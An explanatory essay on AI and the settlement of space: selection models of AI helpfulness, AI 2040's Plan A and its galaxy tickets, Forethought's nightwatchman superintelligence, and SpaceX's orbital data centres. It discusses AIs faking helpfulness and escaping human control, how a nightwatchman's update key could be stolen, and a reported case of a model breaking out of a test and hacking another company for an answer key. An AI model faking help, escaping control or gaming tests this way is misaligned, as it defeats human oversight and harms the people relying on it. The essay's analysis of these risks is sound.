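If a helpful instance does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and the weight has no maximum, half of all instances must be helpful. The required share falls to 40 percent if the human population's own growth, divided by the maximum weight, equals a fifth of that harm. In the earlier example, selection makes at most 20 percent of instances helpful. If AIs can also outgrow people without human help, they come to vastly outnumber people, and the human population falls towards zero.

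The two shares would match only by coincidence, because the favoured share doesn't depend on how much AIs help or harm people. A thriving human population may benefit all AIs, but it benefits those that never helped just as much. A lineage gains from helping only when people single it out for restoration or reward.

In some cases AIs continue to help while people die out. Suppose people need at least 10 percent of instances to be helpful in order to survive. In the same example, with AIs that can't restore themselves, people must judge correctly more than 86 percent of the time for any helping to last, and more than 92 percent of the time for helping to stay above the 10 percent they need. Between those two rates, some AIs still help, but the population shrinks.

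Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad ranges. Selection produced enough help in only 2.4 percent of them, or 36 percent with a reward of 20 percent. They warn that these percentages aren't probabilities, since nobody knows the right ranges. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that unhelpful AIs always harm people. An AI that uses up farmland harms people, but one that looks for primes on an asteroid might not affect them.

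Punishing unhelpful AIs makes honest help spread only if the punishment is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose people let AIs they judge to be unhelpful make fewer copies, but misjudge 10 percent of them. Suppose also that helping reduces an AI's copies by 10 percent, faking help by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent. Then honest help spreads only if the punishment takes away between about 12 and 56 percent of an AI's copies. Below that range, AIs that ignore people make more copies than honest ones, and above it fakers do, because honest AIs sometimes get punished by mistake and successful fakers never do.

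### Who would check the AIs

Somebody has to make the effort to find out which AIs were helpful. Lo and Zhao treat this checking as a habit that some people have and pass on to their children. Only those who check make the effort, but everyone benefits when AIs become more helpful. If everyone benefits equally, people who check have fewer children than others, and the habit dies out. If checkers get an extra benefit, the habit can last, but only when enough people have it to change what AIs do.

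Two runs of the model start from the same intermediate share of checkers. In the slow run, the number of AIs per person grows at a rate of 0.02 per human generation and doubles about every 35 generations. In the fast run, the rate is 0.2 and the number doubles every three and a half generations, or roughly once a century. Checking dies out in the slow run and spreads to everyone in the fast one. As AIs become a bigger part of life, checkers gain more from having helpful ones, but in the slow run this happens too late to save checking.

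The runs take the growth of AI as given and track only the share of people who check, so they don't show whether the human population grows or shrinks. Faster growth also spreads limited human help over more AIs, which makes them less helpful. And people needn't wait centuries for the habit of checking to spread, since a government can tax everybody to pay for inspectors, as it does for food safety. For these reasons, the results don't imply that people should want AIs to multiply quickly.

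### How falling human numbers make AIs less helpful

A larger human population can repair more, which gives AIs more reason to help people, which lets the population grow further. The loop can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated it, assuming that people's ability to restore AIs was proportional to the human population and that AIs could partly restore themselves. People needed 32 percent of instances to be helpful. By the formula above, this requires people to be about six times as good at restoring AIs as the AIs are. If people are less than twice as good, the AIs stop helping completely.

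Two runs with the same starting point had opposite outcomes. In one, five shocks hit the AIs during the first human generation. The AIs multiplied slowly, which gave the human population time to grow, and by the fourth generation enough AIs were helping for it to keep growing. In the other run, there was only one shock, the AIs multiplied before there were enough people, and the human population fell towards zero. In 52 percent of 1,000 runs, the human population got past the danger point within ten generations.

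So early failures of AI were good for people in this model, and luck decided the outcome. But the simulation assumes that AIs immediately adopt the behaviour that selection favours. Lo and Zhao calculate that in practice this adjustment can take dozens of human generations, so people would have longer to notice what was happening and change their response.

### Humans as insurance against a solar storm

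The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us, as we depend on lower animals. Lo and Zhao find that dependence can protect people even from AIs that don't help enough. In another of their simulations, AIs couldn't restore themselves at all, and only 20 percent of instances were helpful, however many people there were. The human population fell, which left fewer people to repair the AIs. Further shocks then made the AI population collapse, and with fewer AIs, the human population recovered.

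A severe solar storm could be such a shock. In 1859 the Carrington Event, a storm of charged particles from the Sun, disrupted telegraph networks. Estimates of the chance of a similar storm in any ten years range from about 3 to 10 percent, or 60 to 96 percent over three centuries. Such a storm today might shut down power grids over large areas. A civilisation of machines might be unable to recover, because the robots that repaired the power stations would need parts from factories that had no power. People could still grow food and use hand tools, so they could gradually get the power stations and factories running again. An AI with no moral concern for us would then have a selfish reason to keep us alive.

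This would give the AI a reason to keep some people, perhaps a few thousand engineers and their families, but hardly eight billion. It would give the AI no reason to let them vote or settle other planets. People would also be rather poor insurance, because they depend on electricity for much of their food and water, and survivors might need decades to restart chip factories from scratch.

The argument would no longer hold once machines had their own backup, such as robots, generators and spare chips in a deep shelter disconnected from the grid. The backup needn't be large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, shocks hit 5 percent of AI generations, and in the other generations, AIs that spend everything on copying multiply by 1.5. By their formula, these AIs could keep growing without human help if just one in about 2,200 came back after each shock. Space settlement would therefore remove this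 reason for keeping people alive, because a base on Mars or in another star system could provide that backup, and the further apart the bases are, the less likely one disaster is to destroy them all.

### Settlements light-years apart

Salib and Goldstein's model relies on courts, which would be of little use between stars. A court on Earth would learn of a breach at Alpha Centauri years late and would need someone there to enforce its judgment. If the parties had to wait for a reply to each offer before making the next, 1,667 deals would take about 14,600 years, although they could save time by negotiating many deals at once. They could trade little except information, since shipping goods would be very expensive and a person on Earth can't repair a server four light-years away. Beyond Ord's limit for a return trip, there could be no repeated trade.

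The model also leaves out how distance changes war. A craft that left Alpha Centauri at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only 16 days after the light from its launch, so the defenders would get almost no warning. But an attacker could hardly destroy every settlement of a civilisation spread over many stars, and the survivors could strike back. It's unclear which effect would matter more. Salib and Goldstein also want to deny AIs any right to privacy, unlimited copying or self-improvement, because people can't bargain well with an opponent whose strength they don't know. An AI a thousand light-years away would have all three freedoms regardless of the law, and people on Earth would be judging its strength from thousand-year-old news.

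Lo and Zhao treat people and AIs as two populations that share one world. AIs around a star with no people would have nobody nearby to repair or reward them, so selection there would favour AIs that give no help at all. Suppose helping leaves an AI with 5 percent fewer copies each generation, there are 50 AI generations in a human one, and helpful AIs get no better treatment than others. The ratio of fully helpful AIs to unhelpful ones would then fall to about 8 percent of its starting value in one human generation, or roughly 25 to 30 years. A ship of well-behaved AIs could arrive with very different ones in charge if they had copied themselves and competed on the way. Its makers would have to prevent that competition, for instance by sending few copies and checking each new one against the original.

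Distance also limits how far the shocks that make insurance worthwhile can spread. A solar storm here doesn't affect machines at another star, though a fault in shared software might. People on Earth also may not suffer from what unhelpful AIs do in another galaxy, unless those AIs come back for more resources.

In one respect, separation improves people's prospects in the model. If ten star systems each had their own humans and AIs, and people in each had the simulation's 52 percent chance of getting past the danger point, the chance that they would fail in every system is about 1 in 1,500. But the systems that people lost would be full of AIs selected for making as many copies as possible, and some of those AIs might travel to the systems where people were doing well. The model leaves out migration, so we can't use it to estimate how long those people would last.

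## AI 2040 and its plan for allocating distant galaxies

A court on Earth can't do much for people or AIs around other stars, so a deal about who owns those stars has to include its own means of enforcement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published it in July 2026, a little over a year after *AI 2027*. They call its main scenario Plan A because it sets out what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and people then divide up the reachable universe.

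The division of galaxies appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to Plan A, explains in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept galaxy auctions out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington. That was probably wise, though an early commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of the piece was still too strange for them.

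### The ten-year delay

Plan A starts with a treaty that should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The few companies that make advanced AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors use sales records to trace the chips that already exist. The team expects them to find 98.5 percent. All of these chips go to data centres that the rival country can audit. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to use those chips to gain a decisive lead.

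In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that the parties should be able to undo the progress they make under the treaty. For example, the United States could build new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If the treaty broke down, each could destroy the other's without bloodshed.

By the mid-2030s AIs match the best human experts, and governments hold them at that level for several years. Huge numbers of these AIs work under guard on aligning their successors, while others take over most paid work. Everyone gets a dividend, which reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Around 2040, once governments are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Human politicians still decide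 ordinary policy, but AIs control the nuclear weapons and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup.

No one builds a superintelligence until then. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to make it safe, Alexander would give them that long. By Ord's figures, those 60 extra years would put about 180 more of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach.

AI 2040 puts the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if such a plan is carried out. Some readers are much more pessimistic. One commenter told the AI Futures Project that researchers will probably find a way to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres then wouldn't protect anyone. In the discussion that followed, an AI 2040 author said that the stricter Plan S, which freezes AI capabilities, might be even better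 than Plan A.

### A ticket for everybody

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone gets a "ticket", a claim on part of space. One reader estimates a ticket's expected size at a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two galaxies by Ord's count. People may sell their tickets, so someone with no interest in galaxies could exchange theirs for a house by the sea.

Trade is useful even to people who want to keep their share, because some galaxies are much closer to Earth than others. Suppose a woman wants her descendants to be able to visit Earth, while a utilitarian wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't care where they live. If she gives him two remote galaxies for one nearby, both are better off.

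AI 2040 also discusses other ways of allocating space. One reserves 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically. Another releases 10 percent at once, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium and so on, which gives later generations a chance to correct early mistakes. The team also considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it finds this somewhat paternalistic.

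Agreeing on the shares early matters because people who expected to divide the universe by bargaining power would spend the 2030s trying to gain power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are possible only before AI progress takes off. A government that prefers a guaranteed 20 percent to a one-in-five chance of everything has a reason to sign while nobody knows who will win, but it loses that reason once it has won.

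Slavery and torture are forbidden everywhere. Within those limits, owners could run their galaxies largely as they pleased.

The scheme gives each person a ten-billionth, about what they would get if people split everything among themselves, so it seems to leave AIs little or nothing to own. The AIs get authority instead, since they control the weapons and help work out the rules. Alexander mentions one exception during the 2030s, when people would be ready to trade with AIs that escaped or came close to escaping. An AI could then get an offer by escaping but not by behaving well, which is a little awkward. The two bans would protect a digital mind living in someone's galaxy, but anything else it had would depend on the owner. Shulman and Bostrom would give such minds 99.99 percent of all resources, while Plan A would let owners be that generous without requiring it.

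### Whether the rich would buy most of it

If people can sell their tickets, the tickets may end up with those who are already rich. World wealth now averages about $60,000 a person. Suppose the richest people own half of it and spend half of what they own on tickets. That comes to $15,000 for every person on Earth. This small group would get nearly the whole universe if most people would sell at that price, but only about a tenth of it if most people held out for $150,000.

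A commenter on *AI 2040* expects people to hold out, and doubts there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. Russia in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. But many of those Russians badly needed the money. People with an income of $1.6 million a year wouldn't need to sell a galaxy to meet basic needs, though they might still sell too cheaply because they didn't know what it was worth.

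How much the inequality matters depends on what people want from their galaxies. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of well-being, as in the earlier comparison of Shulman and Bostrom's divisions, a person with one galaxy is about 34 tenfold steps above today's average and a person with a thousand is about 37, which is a small difference. But someone who wants to live as long as possible as a digital mind could live a thousand times longer on a thousand times the energy. Even the poorer person could live for an extremely long time. By Arbital's minimum estimate, a single star can run 10²⁵ minds at once, so one mind could live for 10²⁵ years on the energy the star gives off in one year, if it could store it. Someone who values every year of life equally would still consider it an enormous loss to get a thousandth of what a neighbour gets.

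If people expected permanent shares of the galaxies to be based on wealth in 2040, they would also have an incentive to get rich before then, even by taking reckless risks with AI or fighting safety rules that slowed them down. Plan A is supposed to remove that sort of pressure.

The simplest remedy is to forbid sales, as many countries forbid people to sell their organs. A ban would also stop useful exchanges like the one between the woman and the utilitarian. A rule that let people exchange galaxies for other galaxies, but not for money or land on Earth, would keep most of the benefit. It would need good enforcement, since a buyer could secretly pay for a galaxy.

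Another remedy is to hand out only the nearest region now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. People could then cheat by copying themselves before each round, so each person's copies would have to share one claim, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggested for votes.

### Why nobody can enforce the deal from home

If someone seizes a galaxy, its owner has to wait for help, and the wait grows with the galaxy's distance from Earth. The table assumes that Earth sends a force at 99 percent of the speed of light as soon as the news arrives.

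| Where somebody breaks the deal | News reaches Earth after | Force arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | just over 4 years | almost 9 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 years | about 150,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |
| A galaxy 10 billion light-years away | never | never |

Few people would worry about a penalty 5 million years away. If a colony cared even a millionth less about a loss for each year of delay, it would give that penalty less than 1 percent of its full weight. Colonies in other galaxies might also decide that punishment would use a lot of resources and that somebody else should do it.

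Contracts have the same problem. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl will run "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy will run copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl can't tell a computer running his copies from one running hedonium. Even if he learned that Andy had cheated, he would by then have kept his side of the deal for more than 2 million years.

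If defending a star is easier than attacking it, most colonies could ignore each other and live in peace. Forethought worries that a single bad colony could still do harm in three ways. It could race for unclaimed space, burning up stars to launch ever faster probes. It could create suffering on an enormous scale, and its strong defences would keep rescuers out. Or it could destroy everything, if physics allows that, and nobody could punish it afterwards. One speculative way to do this is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light.

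With enough colonies, even very unlikely disasters would happen somewhere. On Arbital's count of 4 × 10²⁰ stars, a disaster with a one in a billion billion chance per star would still happen about 400 times.

### A superintelligence on every probe

The AI 2040 team suggests in passing that every probe could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The name comes from Nozick, who called a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens a nightwatchman state. Forethought works out what the nightwatchman would do:

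1. It travels on the first probe to a star and makes sure that nobody there can ever overpower it. To do this, it watches new industry, and it checks that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
2. It lets a probe leave only if the probe carries another nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing.
3. It inspects computers and other equipment closely enough to stop anyone from torturing digital minds or building something that could destroy the universe.
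4. It enforces contracts between stars when both sides ask it to. Earl's nightwatchman and Andy's could each confirm that the other man was keeping his promise.
5. It might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

The settlers would decide everything else for themselves. The nightwatchman would allow one colony to be a monarchy and the next a commune of uploads. Forethought compares this with two more drastic ways to prevent disasters, filling the universe with a single kind of happy matter or letting a wise AI make every important decision. The nightwatchman would leave people much more freedom than either.

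The plan also avoids the weakness in Moravec's scheme, where robot companies slowly rewrote their built-in laws once they were far from voters. A nightwatchman would check its own code against backups and correct errors, and every copy would have to pass the same checks. Copies that neglected the rules in order to reproduce faster would never leave the star, so the selection pressure Lo and Zhao describe would have little effect.

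### What could go wrong with the nightwatchmen

To keep the chance of even one failure among the 4 × 10²⁰ nightwatchmen below 1 percent, each could have at most about a 1 in 4 × 10²² chance of failing. Error correction might achieve that for random faults, which strike one machine at a time. It wouldn't help against a design mistake, because every copy would share it.

Using several designs isn't clearly safer than using one. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every star gets the same design, there is a 1 percent chance of losing them all. If 20 independent designs each guard a twentieth of the stars, the chance of losing them all is negligible, but the chance that at least one design fails rises to 18 percent. Using several designs is therefore better if a failure harms only the stars where it happens, but far worse if one unguarded colony could destroy the universe.

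The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely. It might have to monitor every large factory around a star, and to enforce the ban on torture it would have to look inside the computers where people live. For an upload, that could mean inspecting their entire home and perhaps their mind. Forethought suggests matching the level of surveillance to the danger. The nightwatchman could tolerate a few people avoiding their galactic taxes, since this would do little harm, but it would have to be extremely strict about vacuum decay.

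No existing government should have this much power, since a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought hopes that engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI enforces a short list of rules and does nothing else. Without such a proof, it would probably oppose its own proposal. But Hein and Baxter doubted that anyone could prove the safety of a mind more intelligent than the one checking it. Plan A would at least give expert-level AIs years to work on the problem.

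The surveillance need not last forever, because the expansion of space will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from each other. If the nearest group is 12 million light-years away, this will take roughly 125 billion years. The nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one group could not spread to another. Forethought notes that most of the lives in the universe might come after that point, so only a small fraction would ever be under surveillance. But nobody would then be left to stop torture, and most of the torture that could ever happen might also come after that point.

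### Defining torture and slavery for minds we haven't met

A nightwatchman can enforce a ban on torture only if it can recognise torture. This is easy when a jailer beats a prisoner, but much harder when a company predicts its customers' behaviour by running detailed simulations of them, some of which suffer. The company may not even know about the suffering. Simulations too crude to suffer might make worse predictions, and someone would have to decide whether that justified running the detailed ones.

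Some suffering also seems acceptable. People choose to run marathons and to love someone they will probably outlive. AI 2040 asks whether pain should be allowed when a very good life requires it. Such an exception sounds reasonable for a widow's grief, but an owner could use it to defend almost anything by promising the victim a wonderful century afterward.

Slavery is just as hard to define. A mind designed to want only to serve would never ask to leave, so a ban on only unwilling servitude would permit billions of such minds. A broader ban on all minds that work for others without pay might also outlaw the nightwatchman.

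The team admits that a superintelligence might have to think hard about where the boundaries lie. When a reader objected that the *AI 2040* scenario relied on this problem being solvable, one author replied that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that handing the problems to them was basically the right move. The author conceded that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very hard, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully.

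That reply works for questions that have an answer, such as what happens in a particular computer when it runs. Whether to allow pain for the sake of a better life may depend on what people value, and a more intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get closer to the truth about that. Somebody would still have to make that choice for every star.

### Dictators and believers

Plan A can't work without China, so the Chinese government would expect something in return. If countries received space in proportion to their populations, China's rulers would control about 17 percent, or 3.4 billion galaxies. By Arbital's figures, more than 10⁵¹ people could live there. A dictator who used superintelligent police to stay in power would rule those people for as long as the deal lasted, and the nightwatchmen would protect his borders.

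Giving tickets to individuals partly addresses this, because a Chinese farmer would own as much of the universe as the head of the Communist Party. But a government that controls its citizens can make them sign their tickets over. Alexander also expects that each country with AIs might give them its own values, or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then bargain with each other to settle conflicts. A dictator's AI would represent the dictator in that bargaining.

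A commenter on *AI 2040* suggests a right to leave. This might be the most valuable rule, since a ruler has to treat subjects tolerably if they can go elsewhere. Leaving for another star requires a ship or a transmitter, a place that will take you, and the knowledge that other places exist. A nightwatchman could keep a transmitter open and tell every adult about it. That would go beyond only banning slavery and torture, but without it the right to leave would be of little use to someone born in a closed colony.

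Another commenter is uneasy about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Someone replies that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals. The alternative is a struggle over whose values fill the universe, and the winner's values might be worse than a mix. The same person doubts that dogmatic settlers would keep one dogma for more than a few thousand years.

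History may be a poor guide here, because AI could stop beliefs from drifting. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, others might copy this to prove their own devotion, and their children might never hear a good argument against the faith. This could happen without anyone planning it. One proposed safeguard would bar people from binding themselves forever unless they understand what they are giving up. It would protect the first generation better than later ones, who would grow up among people already bound.

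Some commenters favour *coherent extrapolated volition* over dividing the universe by ownership. This is an old proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It might avoid giving galaxies to fanatics, if fanatics would change their minds after enough thought. But many people don't accept that a version of themselves that had thought for another thousand years should decide for them. A ticket is also much easier to explain, which matters because governments and voters have to accept the plan.

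### Whether a superintelligence would respect property

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that people will soon be able to exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies. It says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and perhaps Scott Alexander take the idea seriously, and it attributes this to a lack of imagination. It argues that property rights are a human custom, and that it would be strange to expect a superintelligence to give humans the universe because they once bought shares. The superintelligence could instead keep the universe and do what it likes with it, whereas humans might later replace it with another AI.

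The argument is convincing for an AI that wants the universe for itself, but an aligned AI would by definition want something else. What happens to property would then depend on how people align it. If the AI cares about everyone's interests, it might decide that a stock-market bet from 2026 is a silly reason to give somebody a million galaxies, and divide them more equally. If it follows written instructions that tell it to obey the law, property would probably survive. Money would remain by default, because the new economy would grow out of the old one. People who expect to buy galaxies with AI shares are therefore betting that AI will be aligned to follow such instructions.

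Today's AIs don't follow instructions nearly well enough to be relied on to respect anyone's title to a galaxy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answer key. Plan A calls for spending at least ten years fixing such behaviour, and for delaying superintelligence further if that isn't enough.

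Even obedient AIs wouldn't protect owners from the people who give the orders. In AI 2027, a small committee ended up controlling the superintelligence. Such a committee could cancel every ticket, just as new elites have often taken the property of old ones. Conspirators inside an AI company would have to replace its alignment staff and retrain its models without anybody noticing, which would be difficult while rivals were watching. Plan A would make such a conspiracy even harder by requiring companies to publish their research and by letting several companies in different countries reach the same level.

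*On Owning Galaxies* therefore gives people a good reason not to count on getting a galaxy, but it is a weaker objection to planning how to share them. A ticket would be worth something only if a superintelligence with an overwhelming military advantage had agreed to honour it, and for that to happen, people would already have had to solve the problem that is the essay's main concern.

### Who could still change course

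An ordinary treaty can still work before the first launch, because everybody who matters is in the solar system. After that, a head start may matter a great deal. *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report on what very fast settlement would require, concludes that if two groups race and each can see what the other has, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. It also finds that settling nearby space slowly is a good way to gain the resources for fast, distant travel. So a group that takes the asteroids first might use their resources to win a later race for the galaxies.

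A single unauthorised launch would spoil the plan. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, which humanity now uses in less than half an hour. In the rich world of 2040, many organisations could afford that much energy. An official probe that left later at the same speed would never catch up, and every star on its route would already be occupied. To prevent such a launch, inspectors would have to watch every powerful laser in the solar system from the start.

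Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that nobody locks in the future by accident. The nightwatchman is harder to make temporary than a treaty, which can expire. Nobody can overpower this superintelligence, so it will give up its role only if its makers built it to do so.

Forethought would also have the nightwatchmen accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after everybody has voted for a new prohibition or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Radio messages travel slightly faster than the probes, so a correction could overtake a probe that had already left. If a probe left for Andromeda at 99 percent of the speed of light, a correction sent up to about 25,000 years later would arrive first. For more than 2 billion years, a message from Earth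 could still reach every galaxy that the first probes could settle.

Voting is much slower. A vote that included the far side of the Milky Way would take about 150,000 years, because the question has to travel there and the answers back. Settlers beyond Ord's limit for a return trip could receive new rules from Earth but could never get a vote back to it. They would live permanently under laws made by strangers, who in many cases would have been dead for billions of years.

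The update channel is also the most obvious thing to steal. If a nightwatchman obeyed any message with a certain digital signature, anyone who got hold of the signing key could rewrite the law for every star within reach. The settlers couldn't refuse, because nobody around their star can overpower the nightwatchman. Requiring signatures from many different stars would make theft harder, but it would also slow down a warning about a newly discovered danger. Leaving out the channel would prevent its theft, but then nobody could correct the makers' mistakes, and the settlers would live under whatever the people of the 2040s believed about torture, slavery and property until the nightwatchmen switched themselves off.

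## SpaceX and xAI's plan to send both people and AI into space

Plan A would have governments agree on terms before anyone launched for the stars. Meanwhile, one company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, says it has carried more than 80 percent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk wants the combined company to send both computers and people into space, and he expects revenue from the computers to fund sending people.

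### What SpaceX announced

Musk explained the purchase in a statement that SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprints almost in full. He argued that AI needs more electricity and cooling than the Earth can supply without hardship, so data centres should move to orbit, where the Sun nearly always shines. SpaceX would launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Launching a million tons of them a year, at 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts a year. For comparison, The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* cites an estimate that AI data centres in the United States used about 4 gigawatts in 2024.

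Later, factories on the Moon would build satellites from lunar material. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket, would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of them a year. Musk presents this as progress towards a "Kardashev II" civilisation, one that uses the full power of its star.

The last step is much bigger than he makes it sound. If SpaceX added 1,000 terawatts of capacity a year, it would need about 4 billion years to capture one percent of the Sun's output. If its factories doubled their production every two years, it would take about 60 years. At 100 kilowatts per ton, the satellites would weigh more than half as much as the Moon. So the plan depends on factories that multiply, as Moravec's did, and eventually on more material than anyone could reasonably take from the Moon.

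Musk also wrote that the two companies would try to make a "sentient sun" and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Taken literally, a sentient sun would be a swarm of solar-powered computers that has experiences. He didn't explain how anyone could tell whether it had them, or whether the consciousness sent to the stars would be that of humans, uploads or machines. Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" would result if the computers felt nothing and no people went with them.

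### What exists so far

By early December 2026, SpaceX had a licence, a server design and a rocket that had reached orbit twice, but it had not launched any of its Starmind data-centre satellites.

The rocket is Starship, which SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, 2026) and did so again on 13 November. Each flight released 26 satellites for SpaceX's Starlink internet network. Google and a smaller company, Starcloud, have already put experimental AI satellites in orbit, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026).

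The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American satellites, granted the licence on 25 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the licence lapses unless SpaceX has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. Humanity has launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957.

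The FCC's approval is more limited than it looks from the headline number. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, but *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) points out that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that height. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan before it launches any of those higher satellites. The FCC also declined to review the environmental effects and left it to others to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense.

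On 1 December SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia showed the server rack for the satellites, which holds 72 AI chips and is about a third the size of the ground version. The lunar factories, the mass driver and the cities on the Moon and Mars are still only announcements.

### Who would arrive first

Musk often changes his dates, and according to The Space Review, he calls such schedules "aspirational". The order in which he expects things to happen is more informative than the dates.

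| What goes | Target | Numbers | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI satellites in Earth orbit | First in mid-2027, very many by 2029 | Up to 1 million | Licence and server design |
| Humanoid robots to Mars | End of 2026, in a plan from 2025 | A few ships | None sent |
| Starship to the Moon without a crew | March 2027 | One landing | None sent |
| A city on the Moon | Before 2036 | Not given | Announced |
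| A city on Mars | Work begins 2031 to 2033, finished after 2046 | 1 million people | Announced |

The first satellite may come later than the table suggests. Musk's date is the end of June 2027, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind*, while Mediasat reports the third quarter of that year. In the prospectus it wrote for investors in its planned share sale, SpaceX promised AI satellites only "as early as 2028".

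The plan to send robots to Mars is already behind schedule. In March 2025 Musk said that a Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, a humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, and that people might land in 2029 or, more likely, 2031. Starship's only two orbital flights so far carried Starlink satellites. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so if the robots don't leave around the end of 2026, they must wait until around the start of 2029.

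In February 2026 Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, so SpaceX could learn from its mistakes faster there than on Mars. At about that time the company told investors that it was aiming for an uncrewed landing there in March 2027, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Shifts to Moon-First Plan, Targets Uncrewed Landing in March 2027*. The White House wants American astronauts on the Moon by 2028. People could therefore visit the Moon before any satellite factory is built there.

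Settlers would come last and in much smaller numbers than the machines. In 2025 Musk planned to send 500 ships to Mars during a single launch window in 2033. If SpaceX repeated that every 26 months with 100 people on every ship, it would take about 43 years to settle a million people, assuming nobody came back and no children were born on Mars.

A million satellites with a peak power of 250 kilowatts each could supply 250 gigawatts. The earlier estimate was that matching one human brain takes home graphics cards drawing about 60 kilowatts, so the satellites could run about 4 million human-sized minds, if anyone knew how to write the software. The true number would probably be higher, because data-centre chips do more work per watt.

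Musk's pay is tied to sending both people and AI into space. He could receive up to a billion shares if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). He would get more shares if SpaceX built orbital data centres that delivered 100 terawatts of computing a year. At 60 kilowatts per mind, these could run about 1.7 billion artificial minds, or about 1,700 for each person in a Mars colony of one million.

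### Whether computers can work in orbit on this scale

Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can shed heat only by giving off infrared radiation. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a March reply to objectors, lists this "radiative cooling" among the attractions of space. In April, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, called heat a significant challenge.

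The published design appears to leave little margin for cooling. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that each satellite would have a peak power of 250 kilowatts and a radiator of 110 square metres. If all that power turned into heat and both faces of the radiator radiated perfectly, the radiator would have to run at about 100°C. At 60°C, which would be better for the chips, it would need an area of about 180 square metres. SpaceX could run the computers below peak power, use chips that tolerate more heat or build a bigger radiator, though that would add weight.

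Launching enough satellites is the larger problem. Launching a million tons a year would take 5,000 flights carrying 200 tons each. All the world's rockets together carried about 3,000 tons in 2025. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. SpaceX wants permission for up to 456 from its Texas site alone, according to PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion column.

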